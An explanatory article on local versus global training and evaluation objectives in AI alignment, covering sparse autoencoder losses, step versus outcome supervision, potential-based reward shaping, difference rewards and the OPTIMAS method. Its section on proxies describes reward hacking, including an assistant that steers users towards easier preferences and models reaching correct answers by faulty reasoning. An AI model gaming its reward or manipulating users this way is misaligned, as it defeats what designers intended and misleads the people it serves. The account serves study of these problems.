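# Local and global objectives in AI alignment: layers, steps and components against the whole

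## What makes an objective local or global

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users want. Much of the work is choosing a measurable target and training or testing a system against it. A *local objective* is a target measured on one part of the system, such as a layer of a neural network or a step in a chain of reasoning. A *global objective* is a target measured on the final result of the whole model, chain of reasoning or system.

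Sports teams face the same choice. A basketball coach can rate each player by the points and rebounds in the box score, or by how the team does while that player is on court. The two ratings differed for the forward Shane Battier. According to the Houston Press, the journalist Michael Lewis argued that Battier excelled at things the box score leaves out, such as relentless defence and making the whole team rebound more efficiently. The team's results do reflect these contributions. In the 2004–05 season, according to 82games' *Shane Battier*, the Memphis Grizzlies outscored their opponents by 6.7 points per 100 possessions with Battier on court and were outscored by 4.9 without him. But this rating is also flawed, because some of the 6.7 points are due to the four teammates on court with him at any moment.

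Alignment researchers choose between local and global objectives in four areas. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, they build simplified stand-ins for a model's layers. They can grade a stand-in on how closely it copies its layer or on whether the full model behaves the same with the stand-in installed. When a language model writes out its reasoning, they can grade every step or only the answer. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, they can reward single actions or the outcome of a long series of actions. In safety evaluation, they can test an AI product's components separately or test the assembled product.

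### Layers, activations and losses

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. The numbers that a layer computes for a given input are its *activations*. In the notation of Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, an input $x$ enters as $a^{(0)}(x) = x$, and each later layer applies its own function to what the layer before it produced:

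$$a^{(l)}(x) = f^{(l)}\left(a^{(l-1)}(x)\right)$$

The last layer of a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. Each function $f^{(l)}$ depends on the network's parameters, which are numbers set by training. Even small language models have millions of them. A *training loss* is a formula that scores the network's behaviour as a single number, where lower is better. The training algorithm repeatedly calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it.

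A loss can be computed at any point in a network. Suppose a researcher replaces one layer's activations with a simplified version. A local loss measures how far the simplified activations are from the originals, usually by their mean squared difference, called the *reconstruction error*. A global loss measures how much the model's final predictions change when the simplified activations are passed through all the remaining layers.

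The usual yardstick for that second comparison is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution $Q$ lies from another, $P$:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree everywhere, and it grows quickly when $Q$ gives little probability to something likely under $P$. If the original model $P$ gives even odds to "tea" and "coffee" as the next word, and the altered model $Q$ gives 90 per cent to "tea" and 10 per cent to "coffee", the divergence is about 0.51 with natural logarithms. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives about 0.37, so the order matters.

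### Policies, trajectories and credit

Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary, which Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lay out. A program, the *agent*, finds itself in some state of its environment and takes an action. The action changes the state, and the agent may receive a *reward*, which is just a number. The rule by which the agent picks actions is its *policy*, and one full sequence of states, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of rewards along the trajectory:

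$$Z_0 = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R(S_t, A_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Language models fit this scheme fairly easily. For example, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) treats each written step of a solution as an action, and the problem plus the steps so far as what the agent observes.

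*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) uses the example of chess, where the reward arrives only at the end of the game and is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The reward doesn't show which moves led to a win, though it was surely not the last one alone. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described this difficulty, called the credit assignment problem, in 1961. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish between temporal credit assignment, which divides credit among actions, structural credit assignment, which divides it among a network's parameters, and multi-agent credit assignment, which divides it among the members of a group. The "part" in a local objective can likewise be a moment in time, a piece of a network or a member of a team.

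### Proxies, Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Designers can seldom measure what they want, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable target that stands in for it. Someone who wants to shorten commutes might have a traffic controller maximise average speed. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses this example, and its definition requires only that a proxy correlate with the true goal under ordinary behaviour, here the way people normally drive. Nothing in the proxy restricts the controller to ordinary behaviour. It could hold a few cars at an on-ramp indefinitely so that the rest flow freely, which would raise the average speed but leave the drivers on the ramp unable to get home.

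*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) writes the true objective as $r^{\star}$, the proxy as $\tilde{r}$ and the *proxy gap* as $r^{\star} - \tilde{r}$. In training language models, $\tilde{r}$ comes from human ratings, labels by other AI models or automatic checks. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) illustrates how this can happen with a curve in which the proxy and the true reward rise together at first, then the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising.

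*Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores highly on the reward but fails to do what the designers wanted. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe it as behaviour the designer would not want "if they understood". The qualifier is useful because the designer may never notice the behaviour. The system need not intend anything. The gap between the reward and what the designers wanted widens with stronger optimisation, and it is a property of the proxy, as *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) concludes from earlier work.

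A global objective can be a proxy too. A correct final answer is a global target, but a model can reach it by faulty reasoning. An altered network can match the original's predictions while computing them along a different path, a risk that Braun and colleagues raise about their own global loss. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant that maximises total user satisfaction, also a global target, by steering its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

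### Four questions in one word

Researchers use "local" to answer four separate questions about an objective, and these questions have little to do with one another. The resulting confusion can take a long time to clear up. *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, begins by describing how its author misunderstood that term and needed many hours and a 7,000-word comment thread to find out what a colleague meant by it.

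Whether an objective is local or global depends partly on which part of the system the training changes or the test examines. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) gives an example in which only the part being tested changes. A "skill" here is an add-on that gives an AI agent a new ability, and the safety rule flags anything that can both read files and send data over the network. A skill that reads files and another that sends data each pass on their own, but the same rule flags the pair once a user has installed both.

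Whether an objective is local or global depends partly on where the measurement takes place. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) treats the contrast between *process supervision* (feedback on each intermediate step) and *outcome supervision* (feedback on the final result only) as a difference in the time resolution of the reward. The resolution can also fall between these two, as in *The Critical Horizon* (2026), which defines an intermediate regime with a label every $k$ steps. At $k = 1$ nearly every step has a label, and once $k$ reaches the length of the trajectory, no step does.

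Whether an objective is local or global depends partly on what information the judgement uses. Uesato and colleagues point out that a person grading a reasoning step may be judging the step itself or deferring to how things turned out. *The spectrum* (2022), from the research organisation Ought, illustrates the difference with an AI business adviser. The outcome-based adviser learns to take actions that look good in hindsight, while the process-based one imitates actions that look good to a human supervisor in advance. A judgement can also use too little information. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) warns that a score based only on the latest record can leave out earlier evidence that changes which action is best.

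Whether an objective is local or global depends partly on how far back the optimiser carries credit. A reward at the fifth step may reinforce only the fifth action, or also the four before it. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces all five, even when every step has its own reward. *Myopic optimisation* reinforces each action only by its own immediate reward, which amounts to setting the discount factor $\gamma = 0$. Farquhar and colleagues train agents both ways on identical step rewards, so that the only difference is how far back credit is carried.

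One example from each area, placed on the four questions:

| Example | Part trained or tested | Place of measurement | Information used | Reach of credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: a stand-in for one layer, with a reconstruction loss | The stand-in | The same layer | That layer's activations | Within the stand-in |
| Reasoning: a model learns to write the steps that a step grader scores highest | The model, one step at a time | Each step | The problem and the steps so far | One step |
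| Reinforcement learning: ordinary training with a reward at every step | The whole policy | Each step | Whatever the reward function reads | Back to the first step |
| Safety evaluation: a rule applied to each skill | One skill | That skill | The skill's own capabilities | None, since nothing learns |

The reinforcement learning row is local in one column and global in another, and such mixtures are common. Braun and colleagues train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites one layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They freeze the rest of the model, so the part they train is local, but their end-to-end version computes the loss at the model's output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) includes a loss that also compares final outputs, with a single layer replaced at a time.

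Some methods for training reasoning also combine local and global objectives. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels each step by how often continuations from it reach the correct final answer. Human step labels can also depend partly on what comes later. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators the reference solution and told them to count a step as a major mistake if the correct solution could not be reached without undoing it. Such a label is still a person's forecast rather than an observed result. Farquhar and colleagues insist on this distinction in their method, which lets an overseer reward an action for its expected usefulness but not wait to see what it led to.

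### Why anyone chooses one or the other

People choosing between a local and a global objective tend to first cite how much compute or labor each requires, but which requires less depends on the problem. In interpretability, the local loss takes less compute because the rest of the network doesn't have to run. Testing one AI agent is likewise easier than assembling a whole group in a controlled environment. In mathematical reasoning, the global objective is easier because a program can check the final answer, whereas Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had to hire people to label the steps for *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

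People who label individual steps provide a denser signal than a check of the final answer does. Lightman and colleagues supervise each solution only up to its first mistake, so a ten-step solution has eleven possible labels, one for a first mistake at each step and one for no mistake. A check of the final answer has two. The step-level label also shows where the error is, which makes it useful for diagnosis as well as training. Diagnosis is the main purpose of interpretability. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as breaking a network into simpler parts that people can study in relative isolation.

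Overseers are also limited in what they can judge. Ought gives long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research as examples of tasks where the outcome is not available to train on. An adviser on thirty-year policy, for instance, can't be trained on results that take thirty years to arrive. Farquhar and colleagues raise a different concern, that a long strategy may earn a high reward while no human understands it well enough to say whether it is safe. An overseer who can't judge the whole strategy may still be able to judge its next step.

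The case for global objectives is simpler. They measure what people want, or at least come closer to it than local objectives do, and using them doesn't require understanding how the result was produced. An engineer can measure the power consumption and area of a finished chip layout, but Uesato and colleagues note that grading the design process would take detailed expert knowledge. As a rule of thumb, they suggest outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback for the rest.

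A global objective also doesn't require its user to choose the parts. This is useful for neural networks, where the obvious candidates, such as neurons or whole layers, do not always correspond to separate computations. In safety work, it may be a mistake to focus on the parts at all. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adopts the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's lesson that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, and advises engineers to look for hazards at the level of the system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for groups of AI agents that pass their individual tests, but acknowledges that testing the whole is harder.

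Groups of agents also show why the advantages of local and global objectives are hard to combine. A designer wants two things from each agent's private reward: raising it should also raise the group's result, and the agent should be able to tell what its own action contributed. Giving every agent the group's total as its reward guarantees the first but does badly on the second. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes 168 agents that each choose a night to visit a bar, where any one agent's effect on the total is likely to be lost among those of the other 167. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* states more generally that private rewards fully aligned with the group's result cannot, as a rule, also give every agent a perfectly clear signal of its own effect.

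## When improving a part improves the whole

A local objective agrees with a global one when raising the local score also raises the global score, or at least never lowers it. Researchers have proved that this holds for some bonuses on single steps, some rewards to single agents in a group, and some learned scores of single components in a larger AI system. Each proof depends on conditions, and none guarantees that a learner will find the best result for the whole.

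### Step bonuses that cancel out

*Reward shaping* means adding extra rewards to guide a learner towards a goal that it would otherwise take a long time to find. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm tried this in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the learner for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The learner rode in circles around the starting point, because part of every circle leads towards the goal.

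In lecture slides, Klassen (2016) reduces the bicycle story to a row of four positions with the goal just beyond the fourth. Each move along the row, forward or back, has a reward of −1, and the move into the goal has a reward of 100. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward move along the row. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still earns −1, so going forward and back again earns 1. Riding straight to the goal from the first position earns 106, and each detour forward and back on the way adds 1 to that total. If later rewards count as much as early ones, one more detour is therefore always better than heading straight for the goal.

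Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and adds the following reward to each move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In the bicycle example $\gamma = 1$, and Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now brings an extra penalty of 3. Going forward and back again gives a total reward of −2, the same as with no bonus.

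The same cancellation happens on any route. Adding up the discounted bonuses along a whole trajectory gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \left[ \gamma \Phi(S_{t+1}) - \Phi(S_t) \right] = \gamma^{T+1} \Phi(S_{T+1}) - \Phi(S_0)$$

The potential of each state in the middle of the trajectory is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, both times multiplied by the same power of $\gamma$, so these terms cancel and only those for the first and last states remain. If the final state has a potential of zero, this leaves $-\Phi(S_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. The return of every policy from that start shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

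*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which uses an AI model to supply the potentials, points out that the guarantee holds for any potential, even an inaccurate one. A bad potential may slow learning, but it can't change which policy is best. Klassen adds that the result holds for every policy, not only the best one, so a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original.

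A good potential can make learning much easier. If $\Phi(s)$ equals the highest expected return available from $s$, the best action in each state has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so an agent could choose well by looking one step ahead. This expected shaped reward is called the *advantage*, and it is also used as a step reward in training language models. A designer who knew these potentials would already have solved the problem, so in practice designers estimate them. One of Klassen's examples is a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8. The estimated potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a square eight steps away has a potential of −10.

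Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep a running estimate of the return from each action in each state, and these estimates need starting values. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that shaping of this kind is a modest intervention, equivalent to changing those starting values. A learner that starts with estimates based on the potential and receives no bonuses makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives the bonuses.

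### Where the cancellation fails

The final state's potential can affect which route is best. Suppose a direct route is worth 10, a detour past a checkpoint is worth 8, and the designer gives a one-off bonus of 5 for reaching the checkpoint. The agent can't collect this bonus repeatedly by going in circles, but the detour is now worth 13, more than the direct route. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies reward functions written by language models, makes this point about milestone bonuses and adds that bonuses repeated at every step are worse, because they can favour longer trajectories. To turn the checkpoint bonus into a potential, the designer would set $\Phi = 5$ from the checkpoint onwards and $\Phi = 0$ at the end. The agent would then lose the 5 on its last step, and the detour would be worth 8 again.

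This condition is easy to miss when training language models to reason. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a model's score for the quality of the reasoning as the potential and sets the potential of the bare question to zero, so the step bonuses add up to the score of the finished response. That total varies from one response to another, so it acts as a bonus for responses that score well. This may be a good thing to reward, but the cancellation argument doesn't support the paper's claim that the step bonuses leave the best policy unchanged.

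The discount factor in the bonus must also match the one in the return, as *Agentic In-Context Learning* specifies, or the two terms for each state won't cancel. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* cites a proof that the guarantee holds even if the potential changes during training, while *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee doesn't apply directly when the potential changes along with the policy. Both can be right, depending on what the designer subtracts when the agent leaves a state. The terms still cancel if the designer subtracts the same number that the agent received on arrival. If the agent receives 3 on arrival, but the designer then lowers the potential to 1 and subtracts only that, the agent keeps the other 2.

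*TACO* (2026) measures how well a language model could answer before and after it uses a tool, such as a search engine or a calculator, and rewards the difference. This reward has the form of a potential-based bonus with $\gamma = 1$. But the training algorithm then rescales rewards by comparing whole groups of attempts, a step that the theorem doesn't include. The paper therefore uses the theorem to argue that the method is sound, but doesn't claim a full guarantee.

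Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number or adding a potential-based bonus is harmless, but any other change can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who knows little about the environment can therefore rely only on potential-based bonuses, though one who knows a lot about it may still be able to show that another bonus is harmless there.

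### Rewarding agents for their own contribution

Potential-based bonuses apply to one agent acting over time. In a group, the designer has to choose a private reward $g_i$ for each agent $i$ so that the agents' separate efforts raise the group's result $G$. An obvious choice is private rewards that add up to $G$, since $G$ must rise if every agent's reward rises.

An agent can improve its own result while making the group's result worse. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, illustrates this with rush-hour traffic, where each driver wants a short trip and the group's result is the sum over all drivers. A driver who pushes into a queue might save one minute but delay ten others by half a minute each, a net loss of four minutes for the group.

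Wolpert and Tumer therefore compare situations that differ in one agent's action only. Let $z$ be the list of everyone's actions, and let $z'$ be the same list with a different action for agent $i$. A system is *factored* if, for every agent and every such pair,

$$\text{sgn}\left[g_i(z) - g_i(z')\right] = \text{sgn}\left[G(z) - G(z')\right]$$

where sgn is the sign of a number: plus, minus or zero. In words, whenever an agent changes its own action and nothing else changes, its private reward and the group's result move in the same direction. Sizes don't matter. The condition also allows one agent's improvement to reduce the private rewards of other agents by any amount, as long as $G$ goes up.

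Paying everyone $G$ satisfies this condition but gives each agent a poor signal of its own effect. The *difference reward* keeps the condition and improves the signal:

$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i}, c_i)$$

The second term is the group's result with agent $i$'s action replaced by a fixed default $c_i$, while the others' actions $z_{-i}$ stay the same. Wolpert and Tumer call the whole expression the *wonderful life utility*, after Frank Capra's film, in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never existed.

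Three drones search for survivors, and the group earns 10 for each different site it covers. Drones 1 and 2 are at the northern site and drone 3 is at the eastern one, so $G = 20$. A drone's difference reward is $G$ minus what the group would earn if that drone took the default action of staying at base. Without drone 1 the group would still cover both sites, so drone 1's difference reward is $20 - 20 = 0$. Drone 3's is $20 - 10 = 10$. If drone 1 flies to the southern site, $G$ rises to 30 and drone 1's difference reward rises to $30 - 20 = 10$. Both rise by 10 because the subtracted term doesn't depend on drone 1's action.

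Now suppose drone 3 drifts to the northern site just as drone 1 leaves it. The group covers the southern and northern sites, so $G$ is still 20, and a learner rewarded with $G$ would get no sign that drone 1 had made a good move. Drone 1's difference reward rises from 0 to $20 - 10 = 10$, which reflects the improvement. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* describes the subtraction as removing some of the noise that other agents' activity causes.

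Difference rewards are one of several kinds of reward that make a system factored. Wolpert and Tumer prove that a system is factored exactly when each private reward is an increasing function of $G$, where the function may depend on the other agents' actions but not on the agent's own. Any default therefore keeps the system factored, but some defaults give a clearer signal than others. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* recommends subtracting the average result over all the actions the agent could have taken, and calls the resulting reward the *aristocrat utility*. Under some approximations, this gives the clearest signal of any difference reward, but the average can be hard to compute.

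Tumer and Wolpert tested these rewards on a selection problem with 100 faulty measuring devices. Each device had a fixed error, and one agent per device decided whether to include it. The group's aim was to make the errors of the included devices cancel out. They averaged 1,000 runs of 200 time steps. Agents rewarded for the group's result had trouble learning and did worse than a simple search that kept any random change that helped. Agents rewarded with the aristocrat utility did best, and with 1,000 devices they beat the simple search by a factor of up to twenty. The version with a fixed default was perfectly aligned with the group's aim but left most of the possible gain unrealised, and its results improved only about as fast as those of random selection as the number of devices grew.

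### The cost of asking what would have happened

A difference reward needs the value of $G$ for a combination of actions that never took place. When $G$ is a known formula, this takes one extra calculation per agent. Wolpert and Tumer limit the computation by overwriting the agent's action, and whatever it affected, with fixed values instead of working out how the system would have evolved.

This takes more work when nobody can write $G$ as a formula. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, notes that the designer must then either run the environment again or build a model that predicts the result. Running it again is often impossible in the physical world, but it can be fairly easy for agents that communicate in text. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this by returning a team of language-model agents to the moment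 before one agent wrote a message, sampling several alternative messages, and letting the rest of the team finish the task from each one. An alternative's credit is its average final reward minus the average for the other alternatives.

Apart from sampling noise, this credit is guaranteed to be exact as long as restarting from the team's written record restores everything that influences what happens next. On a team of two agents, Chen and colleagues ran each alternative four times and found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the resulting ranking and a more careful one based on sixteen runs. Two of the careful rankings correlate at only 0.73 with each other, so there was little room for improvement. A model trained on the same runs to predict the credit reached 0.29.

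Chen and colleagues also examine the practice of deleting an agent's message, which takes less compute and amounts to a difference reward with silence as the default. Deletion shifts the credit of every alternative at that point by the same amount, so it preserves their ranking, as Wolpert and Tumer's theorem would predict. But the shift differs from one point to the next, which distorts comparisons between agents.

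The number of runs grows quickly. Four alternatives with four runs each make 16 partial runs for every message, so a chain of ten agents needs 160 for a single task. A fixed limit of eight runs is too low to compare even two alternatives for each of five messages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists this growth as the method's limitation. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) gets more from each run by using the same random draws in the actual run and the alternative one, so that less of the difference between them is due to chance.

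### Learning a local reward from the whole system's results

Another way to save runs is to use some of them to learn a score for local outputs, then optimise against that score. *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) does this for *compound AI systems*, which chain together components such as language models and search tools. One of its systems answers questions that require facts from more than one document. Separate components rewrite the question, extract key information, retrieve passages, write a hint and write the answer. Adjusting them together is awkward because some have prompts to rewrite and others have numerical settings, and because every trial of the whole system costs money.

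Optimas gives each component $k$ a *local reward function* $r_k(x, y)$, which scores the component's output $y$ given its input $x$. The function has the *local-global alignment* property if, for any input $x$ and any two possible outputs $a$ and $b$,

$$r_k(x, a) \geq r_k(x, b) \implies \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid a\right] \geq \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid b\right]$$

Here $R$ is the global reward for the system's final output, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random behaviour of the downstream components. As with factoredness, only the order has to match. An output with a higher local score must lead to a final result that is at least as good on average.

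To train the function for the question rewriter, say, Optimas runs the system up to that component and samples two different rewrites. It then runs the downstream components several times from each. If one rewrite leads to a correct answer in three runs out of four and the other in one out of four, the first becomes the preferred output. Writing $d$ for the preferred rewrite's local score minus the other's, the training loss for the pair is

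$$\log\left(1 + e^{-d}\right)$$

If the local scores are 2 for the preferred rewrite and 1 for the other, $d$ is 1 and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is about 1.31, so training pushes the preferred rewrite's score above the other's. Wu and colleagues prove that the function with the lowest possible loss has the alignment property.

In practice, learned rewards only approximate the ideal. On held-out pairs, they ranked the better output higher 77.96 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 65.28 per cent for the medical system to 90.57 per cent for the code-writing one. GPT-4o, given 20 examples as a guide, picked the better output 49.52 per cent of the time, no better than chance. This suggests that an intermediate output is hard to judge without knowing what later components will do with it. In tests on two components, more accurate local rewards tended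 to produce a better final result.

These rewards become outdated as the system changes. A local reward for the question rewriter depends on how the current retriever and answer writer respond to its rewrites. If Optimas changes the answer writer's prompt, the same rewrite may lead to a different result, and the old scores can be wrong. Components downstream of a change also begin to receive inputs unlike any that their own reward functions were trained on. Retraining everything after each change would take a lot of compute, so Optimas collects a small batch of new comparisons and uses them to update the reward functions slightly.

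After optimising a component against its local reward, Optimas also runs the whole system on a small validation set, typically 20 examples, and accepts the change only if the global reward goes up. This makes the method less local than the term "local reward" implies.

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 11.92 per cent over the best baseline on five systems, with a similar number of system runs for the main methods. Their results, with each gain recalculated from the best other result for that system, are as follows:

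| System | Measure | Best other result | Optimas | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | Accuracy (%) | 21.89 | 24.24 | 10.7% |
| Medical questions | Accuracy (%) | 67.93 | 69.13 | 1.8% |
| Biomedical search | Mean reciprocal rank | 41.40 | 50.54 | 22.1% |
| Multi-document questions | F1 | 44.90 | 50.48 | 12.4% |
| Code writing | Pass rate (%) | 36.67 | 38.92 | 6.1% |

The recalculated average is 10.6 per cent. The published figure is higher because it measures the gains in product recommendation (14.3 per cent) and code writing (9.0 per cent) from weaker baselines. Some of the differences are also small in absolute terms. The product recommendation test has 99 users, so the gain there is about two users. The two largest gains are over DSPy, a prompt-optimising tool whose search for worked examples Wu and colleagues had switched off to make the comparison fair.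 Optimas came first on all five systems, which is decent evidence that learned local rewards can help, but the size of the advantage is less certain.

A local reward that agrees with the global one also has the same quirks. For the multi-document questions, the global measure is F1, which counts the words that an answer shares with the reference answer and penalises extra ones. The answer writer's local reward came to favour short outputs, and its optimised prompt included an instruction to keep answers short. This is the right way to raise F1, whether or not users would prefer fuller answers.

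### Every part at its best, and the whole at half

Suppose a system has two components, and each can use either format A or format B for the data they exchange. Format B is better, but the components must use the same one. The global reward is:

| | Component 2 uses A | Component 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Component 1 uses A** | 5 | 0 |
| **Component 1 uses B** | 0 | 10 |

If both components use A, the system earns 5. Switching either component alone to B would reduce this to 0. Each component is doing the best it can given the other, yet the system earns half of what it could.

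Perfectly aligned local rewards don't help here. While component 2 uses A, an aligned reward for component 1 must score A above B, because A leads to 5 and B to 0. The same is true for component 2. Even if a faulty local reward led to a proposed switch, the validation check in Optimas would reject it, since the global reward would fall. The example also shows how local rewards can become stale. If component 2 did move to B, the correct scores for component 1 would reverse at once.

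None of this contradicts the convergence theorem in *OPTIMAS*. Writing $l$ for the expected global reward and $v^*$ for the configuration where the algorithm settles, the theorem guarantees that

$$l(v^*) \geq l(v_k, v^*_{-k})$$

for every component $k$ and every alternative setting $v_k$, with all other components left as they are. This describes a component-wise maximum, and two components on format A fit the description. The theorem assumes that each component has a single best setting for any fixed choice of the others, which is true in the example too. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee the global optimum, and describe this as a standard limitation of optimising such problems.

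Factored rewards have the same limit. Tumer and Wolpert note that when every agent is at its best, $G$ is at a maximum along each agent's own axis, but not necessarily in directions where several agents move together. With format A as the default, component 1's difference reward is $5 - 5 = 0$ if it stays and $0 - 5 = -5$ if it switches, so it stays. Potential-based bonuses have this limit too. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no agent can gain by changing its own behaviour alone, and both matching pairs are equilibria here. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that these bonuses preserve every Nash equilibrium in games with several players, including the bad ones.

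The result depends on the starting formats and on which component the algorithm optimises first. Suppose component 1 uses A and component 2 uses B. If the algorithm optimises component 1 first, component 1 switches to B and the system reaches 10. If it optimises component 2 first, component 2 switches to A and the system gets stuck at 5. Optimas picks components at random, so either could happen. Starting from a random pair of formats, an algorithm of this kind would get stuck at 5 half the time.

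The trap exists because the value of each component's choice depends on the other's. Safety raises a similar problem, since components that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. If the global reward were a sum of terms that each depended on only one component, improving the parts one at a time would always reach the best whole. A central planner who chooses both formats at once also avoids the trap, because it can compare all four pairs and pick the best. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns against assuming that what works for such a planner works for agents that learn independently. If both matching pairs had a reward of 10, the planner could pick either one, but two independent agents might aim for different pairs and get no reward.

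Planning for all the components together soon takes a lot of computation. With five components and ten settings for each, there are 45 ways to change one component, 810 ways to change two at once, and 100,000 configurations in all.

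## Interpreting one layer: reconstructing activations or preserving the output

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so labelling neurons one by one explains little. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, this happens because a network represents more features (properties of the text, such as being in French) than it has neurons. Each feature has its own direction in the space of a layer's activations, and only a few are active at once.

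Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to recover these directions. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check the results against, so researchers have to train SAEs on a proxy, usually the local reconstruction error. In 2024, Braun and colleagues proposed a global alternative that scores the SAE by its effect on the model's predictions.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

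The researcher first runs a large amount of text through the language model, whose parameters stay fixed, and records the activations at one layer. GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model in most of the experiments by Braun and colleagues, has 768 activations per token at each layer. The SAE's *encoder* turns these into a much longer list, which gives a strength for every feature in the dictionary. The dictionary here had 46,080 features, 60 times the number of activations. The *decoder* then multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, which gives an approximation of the original 768 numbers:

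$$\text{Enc}(a) = \text{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \text{SAE}(a) = D^{\top}\,\text{Enc}(a) + b_d$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The rows of $D$ are the feature directions. Training determines the values of $D$, $W_e$, $b_e$ and $b_d$.

With 46,080 features, copying 768 numbers would be easy if every feature could be active at once, but such a copy would be no easier to read than the original. The loss therefore includes a penalty on the strengths:

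$$L_{\text{local}} = \lVert a - \text{SAE}(a) \rVert_2^2 + \phi\, \lVert \text{Enc}(a) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sum of all the strengths, multiplied by a coefficient $\phi$. A larger $\phi$ leads to fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The average number of active features per token is called $L_0$.

The penalty also pushes the strengths below the values that would reconstruct the activations best, an effect called *shrinkage*. *TopK* SAEs, a later design, avoid this by dropping the penalty. They keep the $K$ largest strengths for each token and set the rest to zero.

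### Two ways to bring in the output

The *end-to-end* loss compares the model's original predictions $y$ with $\hat{y}$, its predictions when the SAE's output replaces the activations at layer $l$:

$$L_{\text{e2e}} = KL(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\, \lVert \text{Enc}(a^{(l)}) \rVert_1$$

The objective no longer includes reconstruction error, so the SAE's output can differ from the original activations by any amount, as long as the later layers produce the same predictions from it.

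A hybrid version also compares the activations at every later layer with those of the unaltered model:

$$L_{\text{hybrid}} = KL(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\, \lVert \text{Enc}(a^{(l)}) \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta_l}{L - l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $\beta_l$ sets how much the added errors count. The sum starts at layer $l+1$, so the hybrid has no reconstruction term at the SAE's own layer, and the SAE can leave out anything in that layer's activations that the rest of the model doesn't use.

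### Large variation with little influence

Suppose a layer's activations vary along two directions. The first has a variance of 100 and hardly affects the predictions. The second has a variance of 1 and determines whether the next word is "he" or "she". If an SAE has room for only one of them, leaving out the first adds 100 to the reconstruction error, and leaving out the second adds 1. Local training minimizes this error, so it keeps the first direction, while end-to-end training keeps the second because it preserves the model's output.

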